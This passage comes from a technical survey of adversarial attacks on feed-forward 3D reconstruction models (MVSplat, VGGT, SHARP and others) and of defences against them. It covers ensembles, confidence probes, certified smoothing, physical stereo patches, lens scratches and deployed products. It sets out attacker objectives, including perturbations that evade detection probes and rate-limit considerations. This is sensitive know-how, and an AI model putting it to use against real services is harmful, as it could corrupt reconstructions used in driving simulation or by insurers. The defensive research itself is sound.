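|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | clean | 26.38 | 0.869 | 0.128 | – |
| MVSplat | noisy | 24.46 | 0.702 | 0.349 | 58 ms |
| IDF, then MVSplat | noisy | 24.77 | 0.788 | 0.272 | 87 ms |
| DenoiseSplat | noisy | 25.05 | 0.814 | 0.260 | 61 ms |

DenoiseSplat recovered about two-thirds of the lost SSIM but less than a third of the lost PSNR. Its advantage over plain MVSplat grew with the noise, from 0.25 dB at a standard deviation of 0.05 to 1.1 dB at 0.15. The noise at 0.15 is stronger than any Gaussian noise in its training.

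Jiang and colleagues did not compare DenoiseSplat with an ordinary MVSplat retrained on the same noisy photographs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the training and how much from the new output stage. They also give no score for DenoiseSplat on clean photographs, so it is unknown whether, or how much, this training reduces quality on them. They did not test the model against any attack.

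The noise was much stronger than an adversarial perturbation. Its standard deviation of 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255, yet plain MVSplat lost only 1.2 dB. On the same dataset, DepthSplat lost 14 dB under PGD limited to 8 levels.

Training on noise can leave this weakness in place because it optimises an average. Suppose the render $r(x)$ responds roughly linearly to small changes in the photographs. For noise $\sigma z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error is then

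$$\mathbb E\,\lVert r(x+\sigma z)-y\rVert^2\approx\lVert r(x)-y\rVert^2+\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$$

where each $s_i$ measures how strongly the render responds to a change in one particular direction, meaning one pattern of brighter and darker pixels. If one of the 393,216 directions for two small photographs has $s=100$ and all the others have $s=1$, the dangerous direction contributes only 2.5% of the sum. Training gains more from small improvements everywhere else. An attacker who put the same total energy into that one direction would cause nearly 10,000 times as much squared error as the noise does, if the limit on each pixel allowed it.

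Results on VGGT give this argument some practical support. Wang and colleagues trained the model with random colour shifts, blur and greyscale conversion, but the attack by Song and colleagues still collapsed its reconstructions.

### Hardening only the image encoder

Most large reconstruction models begin with an image encoder that processes each photograph by itself. A developer could harden that part and leave the rest alone, by solving

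$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the hardened copy. The copy learns to give a perturbed photograph the features that the original gives the clean one. Only the encoder runs during the attack steps, and any collection of photographs will do, with no 3D data.

*Dithering Defense* (2026), however, states that adversarial training cannot be applied to the frozen encoder of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, without retraining the whole model. This is a problem if training changes what the encoder's features mean to the layers that use them. The objective above is meant to prevent this by keeping the new features close to the old ones, but it can only do so approximately.

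A downloaded hardened encoder probably wouldn't work in VGGT-Ω. The model's encoder started as the public encoder DINOv3, but its weights changed throughout training, so the developer would have to harden the copy inside the model.

Experiments on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, suggest that adversarially fine-tuning only part of the encoder may be enough. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with two adversarially fine-tuned versions and replaced the ordinary layers with fine-tuned ones, step by step from the input onwards. Robustness levelled off early, and most of it came from the layer that turns image patches into vectors and the first attention block.

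This may not carry over well to reconstruction. Reconstruction models need fine texture for matching, and that texture enters the network through its earliest layers, whereas CLIP can recognise what a picture shows without it. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* describes the loss of clean performance in fine-tuned CLIP models as significant, and the loss could be larger in reconstruction.

Hardening the encoder also does not protect the later layers, where information passes between photographs. Small errors that remain in each photograph's features could still add up if an attacker coordinates them across views, as Song and colleagues' generator does.

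### Why some clean accuracy may have to go

Optical flow and stereo networks are more similar to 3D reconstruction models than CLIP is, because they also depend on precise matching between images. Optical flow estimates how every pixel moves between two frames, and stereo estimates depth from two cameras side by side. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 flow, stereo and scene-flow models on 20 kinds of image damage and found all of them sensitive to it. It measures robustness by how little the output changes, so a useless model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly robust. It therefore treats robustness as competing with accuracy, since an accurate model has to respond when the picture changes.

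A small calculation shows how this conflict arises in reconstruction. In stereo, depth is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two photographs. Take a soft shadow on a wall whose brightness changes by 20 levels per pixel. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can make it look as if it had moved by 0.4 pixels. If the true disparity is 10 pixels, that matches a wall 4% further away, or 5.2 metres instead of 5.

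The altered photograph is exactly what a camera would record if the wall stood at 5.2 metres, so no training can make a model ignore the perturbation and still use the shadow to tell the two wall positions apart. At a sharp edge, where intensity changes by 200 levels per pixel, a perturbation of the same size can imitate a shift of only 0.04 pixels. Adversarial training should therefore push a model to rely on strong edges and its general knowledge of scenes, and the model should lose accuracy mostly on smooth, faintly textured surfaces.

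The size of the total loss is harder to predict. Fu and colleagues measured a loss of 1 dB, the only figure for a model that renders new views, but they used four scenes and one-step training. *RobustSpring* tests ordinary damage, so it gives no figure for adversarial training. Oei and colleagues warn that specialised attacks may overcome the defences published for optical flow. Their warning applies most directly to splatting models with known poses, such as MVSplat, which match photographs much as stereo networks do.

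### Guarantees instead of tests

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount.

The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. For reconstruction, a program could add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the photographs, run the model on each, and check whether the depth at some pixel falls within a chosen range. If a share $p$ of the copies passes, then after any perturbation $\delta$ the share is still at least

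$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. With $p=0.99$, a majority of copies must still pass as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ stays below $2.33\,\sigma$.

The model has to work on noisy photographs, which limits $\sigma$. DenoiseSplat still reaches 24.3 dB at $\sigma = 0.12$, the upper end of its training range. At that noise level, the guarantee covers perturbations with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ up to 0.28. Spread evenly over two photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, this is a change of 0.11 levels out of 255 per colour value, about a seventieth of the usual budget of 8 levels. A guarantee for the full budget would need $\sigma$ to be about 8.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

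## Combining models, views and repeated passes

Randomised smoothing is one kind of ensembling. Other kinds lack its guarantee and only check whether several results agree. A service can run several models on the same photographs, run one model on different groups of the photographs, or run one model repeatedly on altered copies of the full set.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these as a defence against perturbed photographs in feed-forward reconstruction. The closest tests were of the cross-view median and STRIP, and neither removed Gao and colleagues' pixelSplat backdoor.

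### Three models on the same photographs

The argument for running several models is that perturbations transferred poorly between them in tests by Qiao and colleagues. On RealEstate10K, perturbations that lowered DepthSplat's performance by 14.3 dB lowered NoPoSplat's by only 0.1 dB and AnySplat's by 0.8 dB.

A service has no true photograph of the new view, so it can't compute PSNR against one. It can compare the models' renders with each other, and the published scores bound how much those renders can differ. If two renders differ from the true picture by root-mean-square errors $a$ and $b$, they differ from each other by at least $|a-b|$ and at most $a+b$. DepthSplat's 6.82 dB under attack is an error of 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1, and NoPoSplat's 22.36 dB on the same photographs is an error of 0.076. Their renders therefore differ by at least 0.380, so the PSNR between them is at most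 8.4 dB. On clean photographs the two errors add up to 0.163, so the PSNR between the renders is at least 15.7 dB.

The table gives these limits for every pair of models, in decibels.

| Photographs | DepthSplat and NoPoSplat | DepthSplat and AnySplat | NoPoSplat and AnySplat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | at least 15.7 | at least 13.9 | at least 14.5 |
| Altered to attack DepthSplat | at most 8.4 | at most 9.6 | at least 14.0 |
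| Altered to attack NoPoSplat | at most 11.5 | at least 13.0 | at most 12.6 |
| Altered to attack AnySplat | at least 15.0 | at most 13.5 | at most 12.8 |

An alarm triggered when two renders match at less than 13 dB would catch all three attacks and raise no false alarms on clean photographs. A majority vote would also identify the attacked model each time, because the other two models' renders match each other more closely than either matches the attacked model's. But both results are based on average scores. Scores vary between scenes, and some margins are so thin that real scenes would produce both missed attacks and false alarms.

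### One perturbation for all three

Qiao and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single model. An attacker who knows that a service runs $K$ models can maximise the sum of their losses instead:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

By a rough first-order estimate, a perturbation made against $K$ models at once does $1/\sqrt K$ of the damage to each model that a perturbation made for it alone would do. The estimate assumes that the models' gradients are unrelated, as the poor transfer suggests, about equally large, and normally distributed. The damage falls because the attack moves each pixel according to the sign of the summed gradient, which matches the sign of any one model's gradient only somewhat more than half the time.

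With three models, a budget of 8/255 would therefore have the effect of a 4.6/255 budget against each. In the one RealEstate10K scene where Qiao and colleagues varied the budget, 4/255 was enough to ruin DepthSplat's render. It would take 16 models to cut the effective budget to 2/255.

Ruining all three renders may still trigger the alarm, because renders ruined in different ways would still differ from one another. To avoid it, the attacker needs the models to produce the same false picture. Horváth and Józsa steered one NeRF model towards a chosen false picture, but nobody has tried this on several models together. A blank picture may be the easiest target. At 16/255, the black-box attack turned DepthSplat's renders of one scene almost entirely white, and three white renders would match perfectly. A service could detect blank renders by comparing them with the photographs.

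### The encoder that many models share

Models with a common ancestor may fail together. VGGT builds on the image encoder DINOv2, and so does Depth Anything V2, which supplies features to DepthSplat. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked this encoder without considering what any later network does with its output. Their attack uses 50 steps of PGD to minimise

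$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\mu,\ \phi(x)-\mu\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\mu$ is its average output over many images. The altered image ends up with features that point away from those of the original.

The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 2.6 levels out of 255, well below what a budget of 8/255 allows. They cut the smallest DINOv2 model's classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and its score for outlining objects from 81.4 to 11.6. They also ruined image search. Pulfer and colleagues didn't test 3D reconstruction.

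Their results on fine-tuned encoders suggest that the danger to an ensemble is smaller. They computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on versions adapted to classification. Under these perturbations, accuracy was only 10.4% after adaptation with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, but 92.4% after fine-tuning of all the weights. VGGT's developers trained their whole network, including the encoder, so a perturbation computed on the public DINOv2 may have little effect on VGGT. A perturbation computed on VGGT's own encoder could still affect every model that keeps that encoder frozen, as FlashVGGT does.

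The transfer tests on splatting models also show no sign of a shared weakness. DepthSplat and AnySplat both descend from DINOv2, one through Depth Anything V2 and the other through VGGT. Perturbations made for one degrade the other's renders by 0.8 to 1.0 dB, about as much as perturbations made for NoPoSplat, whose ancestors use a different encoder. But those attacks targeted the renders, and an attack on the shared features might transfer better.

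### Aligning the outputs before comparing them

Pose-free models choose their own coordinate system, so two correct reconstructions can differ in scale, rotation and position. Mahdi, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *ReVar3R*, worked out how much this distorts a comparison between repeated runs of one model. If the runs differ slightly and at random, the variance of a point $p$ is approximately

$$U(p)=3\sigma_p^2+(\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_r^2)\,\lVert x_p\rVert^2+3\sigma_t^2$$

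The first term is the model's real uncertainty about the point. The others come from random changes in the scale ($\sigma_s$), rotation ($\sigma_r$) and position ($\sigma_t$) of the whole scene, and the middle term grows with the square of the point's distance $\lVert x_p\rVert$ from the origin. If the rotation varies by 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) around each axis, a perfectly reconstructed wall five metres from the origin moves by about 7 cm between runs. Without a correction, distant points look unreliable even when the model reconstructs them well.

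Mahdi and colleagues therefore find the scale, rotation and shift that best fit each run to a reference run. They repeat the fit five times, discarding the worst-fitting 10% of points each time so that unstable points don't distort the alignment. The same procedure could align reconstructions from different models.

The fit would also hide some attacks. MVAP-G makes VGGT's scenes collapse to a tiny size, and the fit would enlarge them again before the comparison. An unusual fitted scale should therefore itself count as a warning sign. An attack that displaces most of the points is harder to handle. Five rounds discard at most 41% of the points, so the displaced points that remain could skew the fit.

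### Voting among photographs

When only some photographs are bad, a program can try to find and remove them. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* describes RobustVGGT, which does this for irrelevant photographs. It first runs VGGT on the whole collection. It then compares the final-layer features of one reference photograph with those of every other photograph, averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of positions. It drops any photograph that scores below 0.65 and runs VGGT again on the rest.

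Most tests mixed 30 photographs of a scene with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes, but the tests on ETH3D used fewer photographs. The table shows averages over the three levels. Each collection has its own unit of length, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| Collection | Camera position error, VGGT | Camera position error, RobustVGGT | Irrelevant photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phototourism | 0.350 | 0.265 | 84% |
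| On-the-Go | 0.121 | 0.058 | 94% |
| RobustNeRF | 0.160 | 0.138 | 59% |
| ETH3D | 0.931 | 0.763 | 99% |

On ETH3D, the rotation error between consecutive cameras also fell from 10.4 to 3.1 degrees. The method needs no training, and the same threshold worked for all four collections. A version for Pi3 also improved the camera estimates but rejected a smaller share of the irrelevant photographs.

A perturbed photograph is a different problem because it still shows the right scene. An attacker with VGGT's weights could keep the photograph's similarity above 0.65 while corrupting the reconstructed geometry. RobustVGGT also never drops the reference photograph. If the attacker altered that one, the filter might discard the clean photographs because they don't resemble it.

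Voting would avoid relying on one reference. A program could split $n$ photographs into separate groups of $g$, reconstruct the scene from each group, and keep what most groups agree on. If an attacker alters $k$ photographs, they spoil at most $k$ groups, so the clean groups keep their majority as long as

$$n\ \ge\ g\,(2k+1)$$

A model that takes pairs of photographs could be run on separate pairs and the results combined by majority vote. Six photographs make three pairs, so one altered photograph can affect only one of the three results. Ten photographs make five pairs, which is enough to tolerate two altered photographs. All the pairs would have to show the same part of the scene, and each would give a poorer reconstruction than the full set.

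Two photographs form only one group, so there is nothing to vote on. Reconstructing from each photograph alone would give two results, and if they disagreed, nothing would show which was wrong. Voting also fails with any number of photographs if the attacker has altered them all, as in the splatting attacks and the MVAP-G tests. This is realistic when one person uploads the whole set. Voting makes more sense for tourist photographs of a landmark, where an attacker might control three out of a hundred.

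### Repeated passes over altered copies

Mahdi and colleagues use their alignment to find unreliable points in one model's output. ReVar3R runs the model on the original photographs and on eight altered sets. Four of these sets have brightness, contrast and colour changes of up to 25% and a little added pixel noise. The other four have the original photographs in a different order. After aligning the outputs, ReVar3R treats the points that move most between runs as the least reliable.

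Mahdi and colleagues score a ranking of points by reliability by removing the least reliable points first and measuring how far the remaining error stays above that of a perfect ranking. This score, called AUSE, is 0 for a perfect ranking. They tested VGGT, Pi3 and MASt3R on six datasets, giving 18 combinations of model and dataset.

ReVar3R ranked points better than the model's own confidence in 15 of the combinations of model and dataset. That result depends on labelled data to weight its signals, which include the model's confidence. Using only the changes in brightness and colour, with no labels, it did better in 11 combinations, and in 5 without alignment. For VGGT on KITTI, a driving dataset, the full method lowered AUSE from 0.401 to 0.237. It did worse than built-in confidence for Pi3 on ETH3D, where the cameras are far apart.

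The extra runs take about ten times as long as a single pass. *Trust It or Not* (2026) avoids them by training a small additional network to predict the uncertainty of each point. The network's weights are available on the model page *Trust3R* (2026), but it works only with MASt3R. In Mahdi and colleagues' comparison, it predicted the size of errors better than ReVar3R did, but ReVar3R ranked points better on three of five datasets.

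Both methods can miss an error that stays the same from run to run. In a simulation, Mahdi and colleagues mixed unstable points with points that were wrong by the same amount every time. The correlation between ReVar3R's ranking and the true error was +0.39 without these consistently wrong points, but −0.67 when they made up 60% of the total, so the method tended to rate the least accurate points as the most reliable.

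A successful attack could easily produce errors of this kind, because ReVar3R's alterations hardly disturb a perturbation. Reordering the photographs leaves every pixel unchanged. Lowering the brightness by 25% leaves three-quarters of the perturbation, and the added noise is only about 1.3 levels out of 255, against the attack's budget of 8. If a perturbation survived all the alterations, the runs might agree on a wrong scene.

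Stronger alterations might expose more attacks. Pulfer and colleagues note that their perturbations don't survive resizing or flipping. A program could mirror all the photographs, reconstruct the scene and mirror it back, then look for differences from the original result. But an attacker can prepare for random alterations $t$ by solving

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_t\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

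In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over a few altered copies at every step. With five copies and 50 steps, the attack needs 250 forward and backward passes, which still takes little compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used this technique to break randomised defences of image classifiers.

### How far to trust the model's own confidence

The confidence map is the warning signal that takes the least compute, because it needs no extra passes. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues, 2026) recommends discarding VGGT's points with a confidence below 2.0, on a scale that starts at 1. On DTU, removing the least confident points made the point maps much more accurate overall, and any threshold from 1.2 to 5 worked about equally well. Filtering hardly helped with points computed from VGGT's depth maps, because the confidence for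 depth was poor.

Using a fixed threshold assumes that a given confidence always means about the same error. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on seven models and 13 datasets by comparing the error that the training loss implies, $\alpha/C$, with the actual error at 28 billion pixels.

Confidence ranked the errors within an image roughly correctly, with a median rank correlation of 0.43. The predicted size of the errors was much less accurate, off by a factor of at least 2.4 in the median case, and outside training conditions the models nearly always underestimated their errors. The most confident predictions underestimated error the most. For MASt3R, actual errors were about twice the prediction at the lowest confidence and 15 times the prediction at the highest. Ranges that should have contained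 90% of its errors contained 29%. DUSt3R did best of the five models trained directly on true geometry, with 71%.

Deng and colleagues could correct much of this with two constants per model and dataset. When they fitted the constants without the test dataset, the median factor fell to 1.35. The correction worked on average over a dataset, but not for individual scenes. Even when they fitted the constants on the right dataset, the share of errors within the ranges was off by more than five percentage points in two-thirds of new scenes. A service deciding whether to trust one customer's reconstruction needs the correction to work for that scene.

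### Pose errors that VGGT does not report

None of these confidence maps covers the camera poses. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* looks for signs of pose errors in VGGT's internal features. It uses 903 difficult image pairs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, or a photograph and a drawing. VGGT's pose estimates were badly wrong on 35% of them.

A linear classifier, called a probe, learned to predict these failures from the features and was tested only on categories it had not seen in training. Given one failed pair and one successful pair, it rated the failed one as riskier 93.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's point-map confidence. On the half of the pairs with the highest VGGT confidence, the figures were 90.0% and 69.9%. Keeping only the half that the probe rated least risky cut the failure rate to 3.8%.

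The signal is barely present in the encoder, which processes each photograph separately, but appears about halfway through the layers that combine the photographs. A probe detected a similar signal in Pi3.

False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. At its standard threshold, the probe caught 88% of failures and 79% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 13% of the good pairs. On a collection of tourist photographs in the same study, VGGT had large rotation errors on only 1.7% of pairs. If the probe's error rates were the same there, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

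None of the work on RobustVGGT, ReVar3R, confidence or the probe appears to include adversarial images. All of these signals except the reordering and filtering steps are differentiable, so an attacker could add them to the loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\beta\,s(x+\delta)$$

where $s$ is the warning score and $\beta$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. The probe is a single linear formula applied to VGGT's features, which makes it easy to include. It is unknown whether an attacker could find a perturbation that spoils the pose and still satisfies the probe, but ordinary photographs sometimes do both. The probe missed one failure in eight, including an extreme zoom on which VGGT was confident and wrong.

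## What is known about deployed systems

The attacks and defences described so far were tested on research code. A company that offers reconstruction may use a different network, keep its weights secret, shrink uploaded photographs or take camera positions from other sensors, and each choice changes what an attacker can do. NVIDIA and Meta document their released models in some detail, while Apple mostly describes what its photo features do for the user.

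### Released models that work in one pass

NVIDIA's *Instant-NuRec* (2026) turns a short recording from a car's cameras into a scene made of Gaussians. Developers can use the scene to test driving software in simulation. The system takes up to 90 images, 18 from each of five cameras. The input file also gives the pose and intrinsics of every image, and can include boxes that track other road users. NVIDIA has published the code and weights and allows commercial use.

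NVIDIA made the network by fine-tuning Depth Anything 3, which builds on DINOv2, on driving data. Depth Anything 3 did worse in low light in the RealX3D tests, and NVIDIA warns of a similar weakness in its own network, because the training data contained few night scenes and no extreme weather. Fine-tuning may have changed how the network responds to low light and to the attack that Pulfer and colleagues ran on DINOv2, but no published test covers either.

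NVIDIA's model card gives PSNR as the performance measure. It lists no test on perturbed images and no defence against them. Its security entry covers access to the data and the model during development. NVIDIA may have run unpublished tests.

A failed reconstruction in a simulator could hide a fault in the driving software. If an obstacle is missing from the reconstructed street, software that would have hit it passes the test. NVIDIA advises developers not to rely on failed reconstructions in safety-critical simulations. Developers still need a way to recognise a failure, but the output file contains only the Gaussians and their attributes, with no confidence score.

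A related NVIDIA tool, Asset Harvester, is closer to the sparse-view setting of the splatting attacks. According to NVIDIA, it takes a few views of a vehicle, pedestrian or rider from driving footage, generates more views, and converts them into Gaussians in a feed-forward step. A perturbation added to the original views would have to pass through the generator, which might remove it or turn it into a false detail that is consistent across views.

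NVIDIA's main reconstruction software, NuRec, uses per-scene optimisation. The benchmark workflow in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) uses 30,000 training samples to reconstruct a single 20-second clip. Results for feed-forward models therefore don't apply directly to NuRec, even though both produce Gaussian scenes of streets.

Meta has released code and checkpoints for its research model VGGT-Ω (*vggt-omega*, 2026). Users must request access to the weights, and an automated process reviews the requests, but anyone can use the online demo without approval. In September 2026, Meta added a retrained checkpoint as the reference for benchmark comparisons, but it still recommends the May checkpoint for ordinary photographs. An attacker who suspects that a service runs VGGT-Ω therefore has at least two sets of weights to try.

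Restricting access to the original checkpoint has limited value once other projects build on it. *MapVGGT*, a research model for driving scenes, includes a fine-tuned copy of VGGT-Ω's backbone in its checkpoints. For the older VGGT, Wang and colleagues offer a checkpoint licensed for non-military commercial use, though the licence is not evidence that any products based on VGGT exist.

Apple has released SHARP, a feed-forward model that predicts a full set of Gaussians from a single photograph. Mescheder, Dong and colleagues present it in *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second*. UploadVR's *Apple's Open-Source On-Device AI Instantly Turns Images Into Volumetric Scenes* reports that an independent developer, Rob Matwiejczyk, has built SHARP into Splat Studio, a free app for the Vision Pro headset that runs entirely on the device. Splat Studio is therefore a consumer product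 confirmed to use feed-forward reconstruction.

The closest attack evidence for SHARP is Geometry Cloak, which Song and colleagues tested only on other single-picture models.

| | Instant-NuRec | VGGT-Ω | SHARP in Splat Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of release | model for developers | research model | consumer app |
| Input | up to 90 images from a car, with camera poses | uploaded images or video, without poses | one photograph from the user's library |
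| Image size | 504 × 280 pixels | resized, for example to 624 × 416 | not given by UploadVR |
| Weights | public | on request | public, under a research licence |
| Stated limitations | unusual scenes, night, extreme weather | May checkpoint not meant for benchmarking | lost and invented detail, according to UploadVR |
| Confidence score | none listed | one per pixel, for depth | none mentioned by UploadVR |
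| Published attack test | none on the model card | none in Meta's documentation | none mentioned by UploadVR |
| Published defence | none on the model card | none in Meta's documentation | none mentioned by UploadVR |

The last column is weaker evidence than the other two, because a product review would not normally cover security tests.

### Products that use Gaussians without naming the method

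Even if a company confirms that it uses Gaussian splatting, attacks on feed-forward models may not apply to its product, because per-scene optimisation also produces Gaussians.

Apple's use of Gaussian splatting does not show whether its products use feed-forward reconstruction. Rubloff reports in *Apple Confirms Personas use Gaussian Splatting* that the company confirmed to CNET that Personas, the 3D avatars on the Vision Pro, use the technique. In *Apple Maps Flyover Is Getting a Gaussian Splatting Upgrade*, Rubloff also attributes the new version of Flyover, the 3D city views in Apple Maps, to splatting, but notes that Apple did not use the term when it announced the update. Flyover covers more than 300 cities and landmarks, and Apple could fit each of them slowly in advance. Apple's *What’s new in visionOS 27* announces support for Gaussian splats in the headset's graphics framework,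 but this support is for displaying finished scenes.

Apple's Photos app can also turn any single picture into a Spatial Scene, which the viewer can lean into slightly. One picture contains too little information for ordinary per-scene optimisation, and UploadVR found the conversion almost instant, so a trained network very probably supplies the missing geometry. That network could be SHARP, a related model, or one that predicts only depth. In UploadVR's test, Splat Studio took about 20 seconds to convert a picture but allowed much freer movement through the scene.

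Apple (2026) announced Spatial Reframing in June 2026 for release that autumn. A user drags a photograph to change its perspective, as if the camera had stood somewhere else, and an image generator fills in the parts that the new viewpoint exposes. Apple says the feature uses a specialised version of an image model that runs on its servers, but does not describe how the app computes the geometry for the live preview.

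In Apple's published evaluation, human graders compared the quality of its models' answers, and red teams, groups that try to provoke bad behaviour, looked for sensitive content. Apple reported no test of whether altering a photograph distorts the geometry. It promised a later technical report with more benchmarks, so it may publish further test results beyond those in its June announcements.

World Labs sells Marble, which turns text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout into a scene that users can export as Gaussian splats. Rubloff's *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* does not show whether Marble predicts the Gaussians in one pass or fits them to generated pictures. UploadVR reports that Marble runs on a server and takes minutes. Marble is meant to invent whatever the photographs do not show, which complicates any robustness test. If a scene is built from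 one photograph, there may be no correct version of the room behind the camera to compare an attacked result with.

### A patch that hides from stereo cameras

One attack on a commercial device involved a depth camera, which measures distances directly rather than reconstructing a scene from a user's photographs. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a printed patch that makes nearby objects look far away to stereo systems, which match points between a left and a right image.

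A repeating pattern gives the matching step several equally good answers, much like the printed disc that confused DUSt3R's camera poses. Suppose a flat board at distance $Z$ carries a pattern that repeats every $p$ centimetres, and the cameras are $B$ centimetres apart. If the system matches each mark to one that is $n$ repeats away, the board appears at the distance

$$Z'=\frac{Z\,B}{B-n\,p}$$

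The false distance is large when a whole number of repeats almost equals the space between the cameras.

A patch with only a simple repeated pattern had little effect on the network RAFT-Stereo, which estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when it was really 7. Adding plain stripes between the repeats, both across and down, raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. Xing and colleagues then optimised the stripes and the texture together to try to make the patch appear infinitely far away.

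The optimised patches were pasted digitally into street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. The table shows the share of patch pixels that counted as pushed far into the distance.

| Stereo network | Patches adapted from two earlier attacks | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 2% and 6% | 55% |
| DeepPruner | 5% and 8% | 97% |
| STTR | 3% and 5% | 92% |

The earlier attacks were designed to alter whole images, so the comparison favours DepthVanish.

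For the physical test, Xing and colleagues printed the patches and photographed them with an iPhone, moving it 30 centimetres between the left and right pictures. The stereo networks still placed the patch too far away, but the error was smaller than in the digital test. Xing and colleagues don't quantify the difference, which they attribute to changing light and to the imprecise way they took the two pictures.

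The camera spacing may also have contributed. The design has five repeats across the patch, so each repeat is about 25 centimetres wide if the longer side of 1.26 metres was horizontal. KITTI's cameras are about 54 centimetres apart, close to two repeats, so under the formula a board 5 metres away could appear to be 75 metres away. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, it could appear to be at most about 31 metres away.

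The last target was an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera used in robotics. The patches disrupted its depth images even when Xing and colleagues turned the patches to different angles. The evidence is pictures without error figures, so it shows that the camera can be fooled but not by how much or how often.

The formula does not explain this result well. The D435i's two infrared cameras are 5 centimetres apart, which is less than the width of one repeat even if the patch is shrunk to an A3 sheet. A jump of a full repeat would make the formula's denominator negative, which no real distance can do. The finer stripes inside each repeat, or plain areas with nothing to match, may have caused the errors instead.

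MVSplat and similar models also rely on matching two photographs, so striped patches might confuse them in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this. Xing and colleagues tested no defence and note that protections in real systems could make the attack less effective than their results suggest.

### A scratch on the lens

A second physical attack alters the camera rather than the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small scratch on a lens or its protective cover can bias networks that estimate depth from single images. When a bright light such as a headlamp shines through the scratch, a streak appears in the picture near the vehicle carrying the lamp. Without a suitable light, the picture looks normal.

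The attacker chooses the scratch beforehand by simulating scratches and scoring their effects on a substitute model. The attacker needs a few minutes alone with the camera, but no gradients or access to the victim's software. In simulated tests on nuScenes, another driving dataset, the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% further away, so a car 40 metres ahead could appear to be 27 or 54 metres away. Tests with real scratched covers also produced depth errors well above the normal variation.

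Most attacks on reconstruction assume that someone can edit the image files, which is hard to do inside a car. A scratch on the lens requires no file editing and affects every suitable scene the camera records afterwards. However, these depth networks process one image at a time. A model like Instant-NuRec also receives images from the car's other cameras. Where the views overlap, images from an undamaged lens might correct the error, but no published experiment has tested this.

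### How deployment changes the attacker's task

The source of the photographs determines who could be harmed. In Splat Studio, the person who chooses the picture also looks at the result, so an attack makes sense only if the picture came from somebody else, as with an artist's cloaked drawing. Driving recordings usually come from a company's own fleet, so an outsider would need access to the files, the cameras or the street being filmed. A service that accepts strangers' photographs and passes the reconstruction to a third party, such as a buyer or an insurer, gives an attacker access and a motive.

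Resizing weakens perturbations prepared for a different resolution. A 12-megapixel phone picture has about 47 times as many pixels as the 624 × 416 input that Meta gives as an example for VGGT-Ω. If resizing averages those pixels, random grain becomes about seven times weaker. As with the wavelet filter, an attacker can avoid most of this loss by making the same change to all the pixels that will be merged. More simply, the attacker can upload a picture that is already the right size. VGGT-Ω's resizing code is also public, so an attacker can include the resizing step when calculating the perturbation.

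Compression is a similar obstacle, and the stripes in *GhostSplat* showed that an attacker can plan for it.

Limits on requests matter most when a model's weights are secret. Apple limits daily use of some features that depend on large server models, including image generation, and sets higher limits for most subscribers to its paid storage plans. Almost any daily limit would make the published black-box attacks on splatting models impractical.

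Apple's privacy design could make such an attack harder to notice. The company promises that its servers do not store the personal data in users' requests or show it to Apple. Under that promise, Apple can't search stored pictures for near-duplicates, but it could still count requests per account or compare pictures briefly while processing them.

An app that runs on the user's own device has no server to limit the number of queries. At 20 seconds per picture, the 400,000 runs of the evolutionary search would still take 93 days in Splat Studio on one headset. But SHARP is free to download, so an attacker could compute gradients on an ordinary computer without querying the app.

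NVIDIA specifies at least 30 GB of graphics memory to run Instant-NuRec and 80 GB to train it. A gradient attack would probably need an amount between the two, because it stores more intermediate results than a normal run. Data-centre cards with that much memory can be rented.

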